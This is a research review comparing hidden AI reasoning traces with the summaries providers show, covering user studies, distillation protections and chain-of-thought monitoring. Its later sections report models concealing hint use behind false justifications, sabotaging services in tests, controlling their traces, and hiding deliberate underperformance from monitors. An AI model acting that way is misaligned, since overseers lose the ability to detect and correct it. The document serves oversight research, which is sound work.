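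OpenAI has since made the traces much harder to extract. In its own tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier question succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the current question, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

Providers' protections also affect ordinary developers. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's new models discard their later reasoning if an application changes an earlier part of the conversation, for instance to shorten it. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. Anthropic introduced its own protections in October 2026 and says they block under 0.1% of legitimate requests, but it charges for blocked requests.

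The developer O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to work out what an autonomous system did. O'Shei concedes that traces aren't completely reliable, but argues that they often give the first sign that something is going wrong.

### Summaries beside the traces they replaced

A provider can compare its summaries with its traces at any time, but outside researchers normally can't. The comparison by Panfilov and colleagues is a rare exception.

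They first compared lengths on a set of programming problems from the website Codeforces, where the hidden traces of several Claude models were about five times as long as the summaries. The cores that Nikankin and colleagues found averaged less than a fifth of the trace, so a summary of this size doesn't look too short to hold the steps a model needs. The comparison is rough, because the cores came from different models working on mathematics and steps vary in length.

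To compare the content, the researchers used problems from AIME 2025. They kept a recovered trace only if its length was within 5% of the length the provider reported. This left 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, each for a different problem. They used language models to flag possible discrepancies, then read all 33 pairs themselves. The length check makes the recovered texts believable but doesn't prove that every word is right.

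In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. It had probably memorised some of these problems. Another recovered trace in the paper opens with "This is a known AIME problem", followed immediately by the answer. In such traces, the calculation is a check on an answer the model already had, as on the easy questions in Boppana and colleagues' study.

Eight of the nine summaries also gave the answer first, so a reader could see that the calculation came afterwards. A summariser that tidied the reasoning into a neat derivation might have kept this order less often. But with only nine cases, the true rate could be from about half to nearly all, and it could differ for problems the model hasn't seen before.

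In the ninth case, the problem was to find the area of a rectangle inside a circle. The trace began with the answer, 293, followed by "Let me verify by computing." The summary also began with 293 but continued with "Let me set up coordinates." The same calculation follows in both. Because of this difference in wording, a reader of the summary could easily think that the calculation produced the answer, when the trace shows that the model was checking an answer it remembered.

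Selecting steps by their effect on the answer, however that effect is measured, would not have kept that phrase. If the model already had 293, neither the phrase nor the calculation after it probably changed the answer. The phrase mattered only because it told the reader what the calculation was for.

A second Opus summary presented a guess as a fact. The problem asked for a + b, where the area of a region is a√b. The model recalled that the sum was 510 and wondered whether the area was 225√3/2. It then stopped trying to remember and calculated the area as 507√3, which does give 510. The summary stated that the area was 225, and two sentences later gave it as 507√3. An attentive reader would notice the conflict but couldn't tell that the first area was only a guess, or that the model had actually guessed a different number.

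The worst published example is a GPT-5.6 Sol summary. The problem was to find the probability that a particular letter appears in the last pair when twelve letters are paired at random and the six pairs are listed alphabetically. In the hidden trace, the model counted 1,920 suitable arrangements out of 10,395, simplified the fraction to 128/693, and added the numerator and denominator to get 821. It ended with a few remarks on how to present the answer.

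The summary covered only those remarks and contained no mathematics. Under the heading "Formulating steps", it described the user's request as a great way to clarify things and stressed being clear and straightforward. It also suggested that the model intended to list two-letter words in alphabetical order, which was part of the problem rather than a task for the model. A user checking the answer 821 would have learned nothing from the summary, and might have concluded that the model hadn't done any counting.

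Panfilov and colleagues consider these faults consistent with a weaker model summarising a stronger one's work. That is a reasonable guess, particularly for GPT-5.6 Sol's terse trace, which would be difficult for anyone to follow. But the faults could also come from the summariser's instructions or the way it divides up a long trace. If it summarised the trace in sections and the user saw only the last summary, the faults would look much like these.

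The sample of 33 summaries is too small to show how common any of these faults are, and the paper gives three examples but no overall error rate. The sample also covers only mathematics, two models and one set of problems whose answers the models may have seen in training. Both companies have since released newer models, and perhaps newer summarisers.

The comparison can show what the summaries left out but not whether those parts affected the answers. Testing that would require rollouts, which outsiders can't run on a closed model. A provider could run them on a few hundred traces and also check whether its summaries marked guesses as guesses.

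### When researchers have only a summary

Researchers can read some models' traces but only summaries of others, so studies now sometimes compare the two as if they were the same kind of evidence. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog (2026)* tested whether models could tell if a statement followed from a long chain of facts and rules. The researchers could read the trace for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best open model, but only summaries for GPT-5.5, which did best overall.

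The paper examines cases where a model wrongly answered that a provable statement couldn't be proved. GPT-5.5's summaries often started along the correct chain and then lost it. Among the other summaries, 14 contained only the final answer, 15 gave a vague and incomplete proof, and 21 attributed the answer to a missing fact that the model could have proved. The paper treats these as signs that the model's reasoning doesn't match the way such a statement is derived.

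For the 14 answers without reasoning and the 15 vague proofs, the summariser is an equally plausible cause. GPT-5.5 may have written a detailed but mistaken proof that the summariser shortened or omitted, as apparently happened with GPT-5.6 Sol's letter pairs. The 21 cases with a wrongly blamed fact are harder to explain this way, because the summariser would have had to invent the fact or include one that the model considered and rejected.

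DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse. In 97 of 100 provable cases, its trace contained a false claim that some condition had no support, although the condition was in the prompt. A language model sorted these errors and the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand, so the count may be slightly off. But the false claims are in the trace itself, so a reader can find the line where the proof failed.

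## Studies of people using traces and condensed displays

A full trace contains more than its summary, but users benefit from the extra content only if they can find and use it. Several research groups have shown people traces, summaries or other displays of a model's reasoning, and measured how well they understood it, whether they noticed errors and how much they trusted the answer.

### What makes full traces hard to read

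In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models before designing a tool for finding errors in traces. Each participant read a trace that contained errors and tried to locate them and explain what had gone wrong.

The participants focused on different parts of the trace. One started by judging whether the model's plan was reasonable, another went to the main assumptions and results, and a third looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself. Several found the trace too long, and some complained that it had no summary. Four had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises, especially where the model had corrected itself or changed direction. Some checked steps by searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

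The study had nine participants, all aged 21 to 31, so it can't establish how common these problems are. But the participants' different starting points suggest that no single selection of steps will suit every reader.

### Tools that keep the trace underneath

ReasonDiag, the tool developed from this survey, splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each claim depends on. It checks factual claims against web search results. It also translates inferences into formal logic and runs a solver, a program that tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

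Users see a timeline of the steps, with arcs running from each suspected error to the later steps that depend on it. Short summaries of each section of the trace appear below the timeline, with the individual steps beside them. The full text is always available. Clicking a suspected error shows the evidence against it.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues tested the error detector on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. It found 80% of the errors on average, compared with 66% for GPT-5 with a standard error-finding prompt. But only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong, compared with 43% for GPT-5. Some of the false alarms probably occur because the solver rejects any inference with an unstated assumption, even a harmless one. The researchers accepted them because a user who suspects a missed error has to search the whole trace for it.

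Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag on two traces. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the solution was correct. They gave it 5.44 for showing how errors spread, and some found the lines between steps too dense to follow. These ratings measure how useful people found the tool, not how often they were right, and no comparison group used plain text.

In one of the two traces, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "but I'm not sure" when recalling a baseball statistic, then later treated the same information as established without new evidence. A summariser that relied on the later sentences would present a guess as a fact.

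*ReTrace* compared two versions of a condensed display with plain-text traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro grouped the steps of three DeepSeek-R1 traces into phases and wrote a short summary of each, which users could open to read the original words. Eighteen people each used both versions and the plain text.

Participants' descriptions of the model's strategy scored a median of 1.5 out of 2 with either display and 1.0 with plain text. On a 100-point scale, the median workload was 20.5 with plain text and 12.5 with one of the displays, and 17 of the 18 participants preferred a display. They took about the same time with all three formats. When they judged whether the model's answer was correct, 17 of 18 were right with plain text, and 17 and 16 were right with the two displays. The questions were so easy that accuracy had almost no room to improve, so the study can't show whether expandable summaries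 help people catch wrong answers.

### Text for training models and text for people

The features that make a trace tiring to read may help a model learn from it. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four models with one to eight billion parameters to answer questions about which events overlapped in time. They compared training on DeepSeek-R1's full traces with training on summaries of under 100 words, explanations a model wrote afterwards, and short, correct traces a program generated from the relevant facts.

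Three of the four models did best after training on the full traces; Qwen3-8B was the exception. This mostly agrees with OpenAI's distillation experiment, in which the student trained on full traces usually beat the one trained on summaries. All four models did better with summaries than with the program's traces.

People's ratings showed the opposite pattern. Bhambri and colleagues recruited 25 people for each kind of text and had them rate five examples on a five-point scale.

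| Statement or question | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 |
| There were no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 |
| The reasoning is consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 |
| How frustrated were you? | 4.58 | 2.04 |

The researchers tested for significant differences between the full traces and the program's traces, not between the full traces and the summaries, but gaps of more than a point on a five-point scale are large.

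The most worrying result is that people who read summaries reported fewer missing steps than people who read the whole trace, even though a summary of under 100 words must leave out most of a long trace. Each group saw only one kind of text, so the summary readers could not know what was missing. They were probably rating how smoothly the text read.

### Rewriting a trace without summarising it

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes PART, an alternative to summaries that keeps nearly all of the trace but makes it less useful for distillation. PART first removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", then moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it.

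People can follow an argument that states its conclusions first, but a student model that learns this order has to produce conclusions before working them out. The self-talk matters because student models predict those words poorly, and training adjusts a model most where its predictions are poor. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can do the rewriting for about 4% extra computation.

Ding and colleagues measured how much of the original traces remained after rewriting. They split the traces into pieces and searched for each piece in the rewritten text, allowing for small changes in wording. They found 91% of the pieces in PART's version and 18% in summaries. They also used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find the closest match to each original trace. It was PART's version 90.1% of the time and a summary 7.3% of the time.

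This second result makes summaries look worse than they are, because a summary counts as a failure even when it ranks a close second. The average similarity to the original was 0.950 for PART and 0.889 for summaries. In 31 questionnaires, most people judged PART's text about as informative as the original and clearly more informative than a summary.

The protection is partial. On AIME 2024, a 32-billion-parameter student model scored 54.2% after training on the original traces and 46.9% after training on PART's version.

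PART also removes information that these tests hardly measure, such as the word "wait," which adds nothing to a derivation but shows where the model changed course. In the hidden trace about a rectangle in a circle, described in the previous section, the model wrote the answer first, apparently because it remembered it. PART moves conclusions to the front of every trace, so readers could no longer tell a remembered answer from a calculated one. Its text should be good for checking an argument, but it is less reliable as a record of how the model reached its answer.

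### Whether reasoning helps people reject wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran the most direct comparison of traces and summaries. They gave each participant, all high-school graduates, eight hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

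Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers, while the other four also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
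| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who read the full trace accepted more of the right answers than people who saw no reasoning, but nearly the same share of the wrong ones. Nobody did very well, considering that guessing would be right half the time.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. But by their own figures, the summary did too. Each group made only about 200 judgments, so the four-point difference in accuracy between the trace and the summary could easily be due to chance, as could most of the other differences.

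Participants judged answers less accurately when they said the full trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and correctly judged whether it was right 56% of the time. When they said the trace hadn't helped, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged this correctly 67% of the time.

Whether summaries help may also depend on prior knowledge. Among people who said they already knew the answer, those with summaries judged correctly 79% of the time and those with full traces 64%. Among people who thought they might solve the problem given time, the figures were 52% with summaries and 62% with full traces. These subgroups are small, but it is plausible that summaries work best for people who can fill in the gaps themselves.

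A much larger experiment found that the length of the reasoning made little difference. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) gave 752 people recommendations from Gemini 2.5 Pro and had them predict whether job candidates would be hired. In the second half, the researchers also showed participants a rating of each candidate's personality and told them that the AI didn't have it.

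In that half, participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with longer reasoning. The personality ratings raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but by only 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the longer one. Seeing the AI's reasoning apparently made people rely less on information that only they had. The longer version was a condensed form of Gemini's reasoning, so the experiment compared two summaries with no reasoning. A full trace, including its expressions of doubt, might have had a different effect.

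Two experiments with ordinary explanations found little or no gain in accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate at solving puzzles, but seeing its explanation only made them more confident. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy barely changed.

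### Errors that readers miss

Summaries leave things out, and omissions are the errors readers find hardest to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one piece of AI reasoning about a moral judgment on a picture and a short scenario. The researchers had removed a necessary step from some pieces and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others.

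Participants reported an error 39% of the time when a step was missing, 69% when there was a contradiction and 66% when a detail was invented. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the error-free texts, so the true detection rate for omissions is probably lower than 39%. Confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", cut the odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, but had almost no effect on how much people trusted the system.

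These participants could compare the reasoning with the picture and the scenario. Someone reading a summary of a long trace often has less to compare it with and may do worse.

People also don't necessarily prefer the format in which they find errors best. In the study by Lim and colleagues, 13 of the 50 participants preferred text that began with a plan, and 11 preferred plain steps. But participants wrongly reported errors in 19% of the correct texts that began with a plan, compared with 8% of the plain ones. They located real errors 57% of the time in text with a plan and 95.5% of the time in plain steps. The number of trials was small, but the difference in locating errors is too large to be explained by chance alone.

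### The theatre trace condensed in three ways

None of these studies compares rules for choosing what a summary keeps. The theatre trace from the first section suggests how much depends on that choice.

One rule is to keep the steps with the largest measured effect on the answer. In the imagined rollouts, 40% ended at 120 just before the correction and 95% just after it. Suppose the figure had been 90% before the wrong turn. The wrong turn and the correction then have the largest effects, and a summary of them might read:

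> The model subtracted 2 staff seats from each of 14 rows, leaving 116 (the chance of a final answer of 120 fell from 90% to 40%). It then corrected the count to 12 rows because the closed rows had already been excluded (the chance rose to 95%).

Users learn that the model nearly answered 116 and what prevented it. They can't check the answer of 120, because the summary omits the total number of seats and the final subtraction.

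A clean argument for the answer would look quite different:

> 14 rows of 12 make 168 seats. The two shut rows take away 24, leaving 144. Staff have 2 seats in each of the 12 open rows, which takes away another 24 and leaves 120.

Anyone can check this in a few seconds. But users can't tell that the model made a mistake or checked its answer. The summary would read the same if the model had remembered the answer or if the summariser had supplied the reasoning.

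The third option is a record that keeps abandoned approaches, doubts and checks:

> I counted 168 seats and subtracted 24 for the shut rows, leaving 144. I then subtracted 28 staff seats, leaving 116. I doubted this because the shut rows were already excluded, so I subtracted 24 instead of 28, leaving 120. I checked this by counting 12 open rows with 10 seats each and got 120 again.

This includes the arithmetic and the history. However, it doesn't show that the correction was decisive and the check had almost no effect, so users might find the check more reassuring than they should.

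| Can the user tell... | Largest effects | Clean argument | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether the arithmetic is right? | No | Yes | Yes |
| that the model made and corrected a mistake? | Yes | No | Yes |
| that the model checked its answer? | No | No | Yes |
| how likely the model was to give another answer? | Yes | No | No |
| whether the trace stated the answer before the working? | No | No | Yes |

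The displays would also differ if the model had never noticed its mistake and had answered 116. An accurate record would include the mistaken subtraction for 14 rows, which a careful user could catch. A summariser told to write a clean argument might correct the subtraction without saying so, and the user would see an argument for 120 beside an answer of 116. That conflict would be a warning, but the user couldn't tell whether the model or the summariser had got the sum wrong.

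For general use, the record seems the best of the three. It leaves out only the measured probabilities, which would take too much computation to provide routinely. Its disadvantage is length, because a trace with 144 sentences may contain dozens of checks. A usable record would have to group them, for example as "checked six more times with the same result". This judgment is based on one invented example and would need an experiment to confirm it.

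### Design choices for summaries

The evidence is strongest for linking a summary to the original text. *ReTrace* found that these links improved understanding and reduced effort, but it couldn't show that they helped people spot wrong answers. In *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, Conklin and North (2026) propose also showing the number of steps behind each summary and keeping unresolved disagreements visible. They warn against replacing several conflicting claims with "a single fluent statement". They have built a prototype but haven't yet published tests with users.

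A provider that hides its traces could link to a rewritten version like PART's instead. This would give users much more to inspect than a summary does, but it would probably also give competitors better training material. To be useful as a history of the reasoning, the rewritten version would have to keep the original order and the expressions of doubt.

None of these studies tested whether marking where the answer first appeared helps people, but there is some evidence that they need the help. *ReTrace* asked participants to find the step where the model became confident in its answer, and 11 of 18 got it right with plain text, compared with 13 and 8 with the two displays. The answer detectors described earlier could add these marks automatically. In the theatre trace, they would mark 116 at step 5 and 120 at step 7.

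These studies also did not test labelling the text as a summary. The reason to try a label is that participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study thought the summaries had few gaps. But a label may not change much by itself. Chen, Gao and Liang told people exactly what information the AI lacked, and seeing the AI's reasoning still made them agree with it more. A specific label, such as "leaves out two failed attempts and nine checks", might work better than the word "summary", because users would know what they could ask to see.

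The summary's wording should also be no more confident than the trace. This recommendation has direct evidence behind it, because Park and colleagues tested how tone affects people's willingness to report errors, though they did not use summaries of long traces. A summariser would keep "I'm not sure" attached to a claim unless later reasoning in the trace resolved the doubt.

Highlighting the important steps is riskier. Conklin and North cite work by Nguyen and colleagues in which highlighted facts helped people recognise correct answers but could also make wrong answers more convincing. A summariser that can't reliably identify the steps that mattered would also sometimes highlight the wrong ones.

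Another option is to show users arguments for and against the answer, and Palod and colleagues' results are promising enough to justify a larger trial. A second model wrote these arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so they can help users judge the answer but don't explain how DeepSeek-R1 reached it. A provider could show them beside a summary if it made clear which text described the model's reasoning.

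## What oversight loses when the reader has only a summary

Users mostly want to know whether an answer is right. An overseer, which can be a person or another model, also checks whether the model cheated, what influenced it and what it considered doing. The evidence may be in steps that don't affect whether the answer is correct.

Suppose the theatre trace had one more sentence after the plan: "The answer file is in the next folder, so I could just copy it." The model then does the sum properly and gets 120. Rollouts from before and after that sentence would nearly all end at 120, so a summariser that chose steps by their effect on the answer would drop the sentence, and so would one writing a clean argument. But an overseer would probably care about it more than anything else in the trace, because the model might act on the idea on a harder sum.

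Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a property of a model's behaviour by reading the model's trace. The property can be misconduct, such as deception, or something harmless, such as which method the model used. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a more capable monitor can learn more from the same text.

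### What a trace adds to a record of actions

OpenAI measured monitorability with three kinds of test. In the first, researchers change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer. In the second, the model works on problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the third, the monitor predicts a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model's code cheats.

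In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Giving monitors more time to reason helped more when they could read the trace. But even with the trace, monitors did very badly on a test of whether they could detect the model reasoning about how to please the user.

Actions can also be better evidence than the reasoning trace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which researchers told the model to sabotage copies of OpenAI's own services during ordinary coding work. Monitors with access to its actions caught far more of the sabotage than monitors with only the trace, and a sensitive monitor with access to everything missed almost none. Overseers who have a summary and a complete record of actions may therefore lose little when the misconduct looks bad in itself. They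 are likely to lose more when the output looks normal and only the reason for it is suspect.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned a hint in their reasoning traces when they had used it to answer a question. Researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. In the published example, Claude chose D without a hint and C, the hinted option, with one.

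Claude's average rate of mentioning the hint was 25% and DeepSeek-R1's was 39%, as the first section mentioned. For a more troubling group of hints, which included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude's rate was 41% and DeepSeek-R1's was 19%. The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

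In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead. An accurate summary of such a trace would repeat the justification and probably make it more convincing by removing the hesitation around it.

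A summary made from the trace alone can lower these rates but not raise them. If a summariser kept half of Claude's mentions, readers would learn about the hint in about one case in eight. It might easily keep fewer, because a mention can be a single remark in a long discussion of the options.

Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived and that the questions were too easy to require a trace. A model that can use a hint without writing anything down doesn't need to mention it.

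### Harder clues

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that limitation in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then made two main changes. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. It also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One of the harder ones gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

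They measured a clue's difficulty by estimating the probability the model gave to the clue's answer without written reasoning. A clue counted as trivial if that probability was 99% or more, and as requiring a trace if it was 1% or less. All three clues they copied from Anthropic's study were trivial for every model they tested.

They also used a looser definition of faithfulness, under which a trace passes if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step in working it out. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. This trace fails Anthropic's test but passes the looser one, because it includes the calculation even though it gives a false account of where the calculation came from.

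In 21,272 traces where the clue required written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the looser test. It also built a detector by giving OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. The detector identified 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue and 96.2% of the cases where it hadn't. It still detected about 99% of clue use when the clue was trivial and the model often failed to mention it.

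At these rates, the detector's flags would be less reliable where cheating is rare. If one trace in 100 used a clue, the detector would flag nearly all of those and about 4% of the rest, so only about one flag in five would be right. METR also needed a rather unnatural prompt, because without it the models ignored many of the clues.

The detector probably succeeded on trivial clues partly because the answer appeared without a derivation, after reasoning that was heading elsewhere. A summariser that smooths over gaps could remove that evidence. In the dream example, a summary might contain only "8 × 2 + 7 = 23", which looks like ordinary working. Mittal and Arike's tests suggest that another model reading such a summary would often miss that something had been left out.

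### Where the two findings stand for GPT-6 Astra

Both findings seem to hold for at least one leading model of 2026. On one set of health questions that OpenAI used, researchers shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers by changing the prompt, but the reason in the trace appeared independent of that change, much as in Anthropic's result.

In another test, Astra had to solve a mathematics problem secretly while writing software. The researchers chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it needed written reasoning. A monitor that could see everything and was looking for unrelated mathematics always detected the secret work, which agrees with METR's result.

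Astra can solve harder problems without writing anything down than GPT-5.6 Sol could. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this with competition mathematics problems, rating their difficulty by how long people take to solve them. Without a trace, Astra solved half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved half of those that take 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training. If the figure is roughly right, METR's reassurance applies to far fewer tasks than it did in 2025.

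OpenAI also found Astra less monitorable overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra's traces were shorter and more often empty. The gap narrowed when the two models' traces were of similar length, but Astra remained less monitorable on two of the tests. The Stack quotes the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying it was too early to call this a trend. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded more pessimistically, from indirect measures, that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

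### Why a summary can't tell an ideal monitor more

Information theory helps distinguish the information a summary removes from the information it makes easier to find. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compares an ideal monitor, which knows exactly how the model behaves and makes the best possible use of the text, with the limited monitors that exist in practice.

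Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and Y the property the monitor is looking for. The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y for a monitor that already has the prompt. If δ is the gain in an ideal monitor's accuracy from reading the trace as well as the prompt, then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

If the trace contains no information about Y beyond what is in the prompt, reading it can't help.

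The argument extends to a summary S through a standard result called the data processing inequality. If the summariser works only from the prompt and the trace, then

I(Y; Z | X) = I(Y; S | X) + I(Y; Z | X, S)

The last term is the information about Y that the trace adds once the monitor has read the summary. It can't be negative, so the summary contains no more information about Y than the trace does.

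Suppose a model cheats on one task in ten and its trace always mentions it. The trace then contains 0.47 bits of information about whether the model cheated, enough to settle the question every time. If the summariser leaves out half of the mentions, the summary contains only 0.19 bits. A mention in the summary is still conclusive, but without one the chance that the model cheated is about 5% instead of zero.

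The bound on accuracy is very loose in this example. It allows a gain of about 81 percentage points, but reading the trace raises accuracy by only ten, because a monitor that always answered "no cheating" would already be right 90% of the time.

### When a summary can help

Real monitors overlook things in long traces. Anwar and colleagues show that a practical monitor's accuracy falls short by at most √(2ε), where ε is no greater than the sum of two errors. The *information gap* comes from misunderstanding how the model's reasoning leads to its output, and the *elicitation error* from misjudging whether the output has the property in question. The researchers expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, and give the example of misleading justifications distracting a monitor.

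A shorter, clearer text might reduce either error. Suppose a monitor detects 60% of incriminating remarks in full traces and 95% of those that reach a summary. The summary helps if the summariser keeps more than about 63% of the remarks, since 0.63 × 0.95 is roughly 0.60. If it keeps fewer, the monitor detects more by reading the full trace.

The equation for summaries also assumes that the summariser sees only the prompt and the trace. If it also sees the answer, its summary can include information that the trace lacks. For example, on the health questions where GPT-6 Astra's trace gave an independent-looking reason, its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A summariser that read both the trace and the answer could report an influence missing from the trace.

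That advantage disappears if the monitor can also read the answer. A summary can give an ideal monitor more information than the trace only if the summariser has evidence the monitor doesn't, such as the model's activations or the results of its tool calls. The probes described earlier could provide such evidence, for instance by showing that the model had its answer before it began to calculate.

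Summarising a trace with the model that wrote it might also help. Anwar and colleagues prove that the information gap is zero when a model monitors itself, because it has the information about how its reasoning leads to its output. But an overseer who suspects a model of misconduct can hardly rely on that model to summarise the evidence. Providers avoid this conflict by using a separate summariser, though a weaker model then interprets the trace.

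### Monitors reading shortened text

Aether's *Extract-and-Evaluate Monitoring Can Significantly Enhance CoT Monitor Performance* provides some evidence that limited monitors benefit from less text. The method first extracts relevant material from the trace, then judges it. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 12 percentage points more misconduct than simple monitors, and 18 points more on subtle tasks where misconduct was hard to catch.

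This supports shortening traces for a monitor more strongly than it supports giving a monitor the summaries that users see. An extraction step can look specifically for signs of misconduct, and the full trace is still available if someone doubts the result. A provider's summariser is designed for readers who want to follow the answer, and it may also be trained to leave out disallowed content.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides monitorability into legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed). Summaries usually improve legibility and reduce coverage.

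*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate coverage and legibility from 0 to 4, then takes their geometric mean. A trace with a coverage of 4 and a legibility of 2 scores √(4 × 2), or about 2.8, and so does a summary with a coverage of 2 and a legibility of 4. The trace is more useful to an overseer, who can spend more time on a difficult trace but can't recover what a summary left out.

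After 200 steps of training GPT-OSS-120B to give correct answers with shorter traces, its average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions, and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME. These losses are modest, and the scores rate the text rather than measure whether a monitor missed anything. But the losses show that text can remain good enough for the task while losing some of what a monitor needs.

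Further training that rewarded traces for being informative about the output recovered 56% of the loss on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80% of the savings in length. In a separate experiment, a small coding model's traces had stopped revealing when its code passed only the visible tests. The same kind of training raised the share of these cases that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while training the model only to write traces of about the same length raised it to 3.9%. A longer summary may therefore help a monitor little more than a short one unless the added text covers what the model did and why.

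Some evidence may be in a trace's wording rather than in any particular statement. For example, "Wait" appears less often in Macar and colleagues' hinted traces. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks on which people and leading models often do no better than chance when they read traces, and tests alternatives to reading, including counting words. Word counts from a summary would be almost useless, because they would mostly reflect the summariser's style.

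### How much control models have over their traces

The value of a trace also depends on whether the model can control what goes into it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over their traces. The researchers gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The leading models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it.

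Larger models had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it, and reinforcement learning cut one open model's score to less than a tenth of what it had been. OpenAI called the result reassuring but warned that nobody understood why control was so low or knew whether it would stay low.

Six months later, some models had more control over their reasoning traces. OpenAI compared only traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because shorter traces are easier to control. GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In AISI's tests, Astra succeeded on 93% of samples and Sol on 48%. Reinforcement learning had reduced control in the earlier study, but it increased control for Astra.

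The earlier result may not have held for every leading model even in March. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its trace than any current model, and that nobody knew because the test did not exist when Google released the model.

In one example from the Astra system card, Astra was told not to reason about the question in its trace. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. An accurate summary of that trace could contain nothing about the answer. A model's control over what it writes in its trace matters more when it has something to hide. When researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and conceal it, a monitor reading the trace detected less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for Sol.

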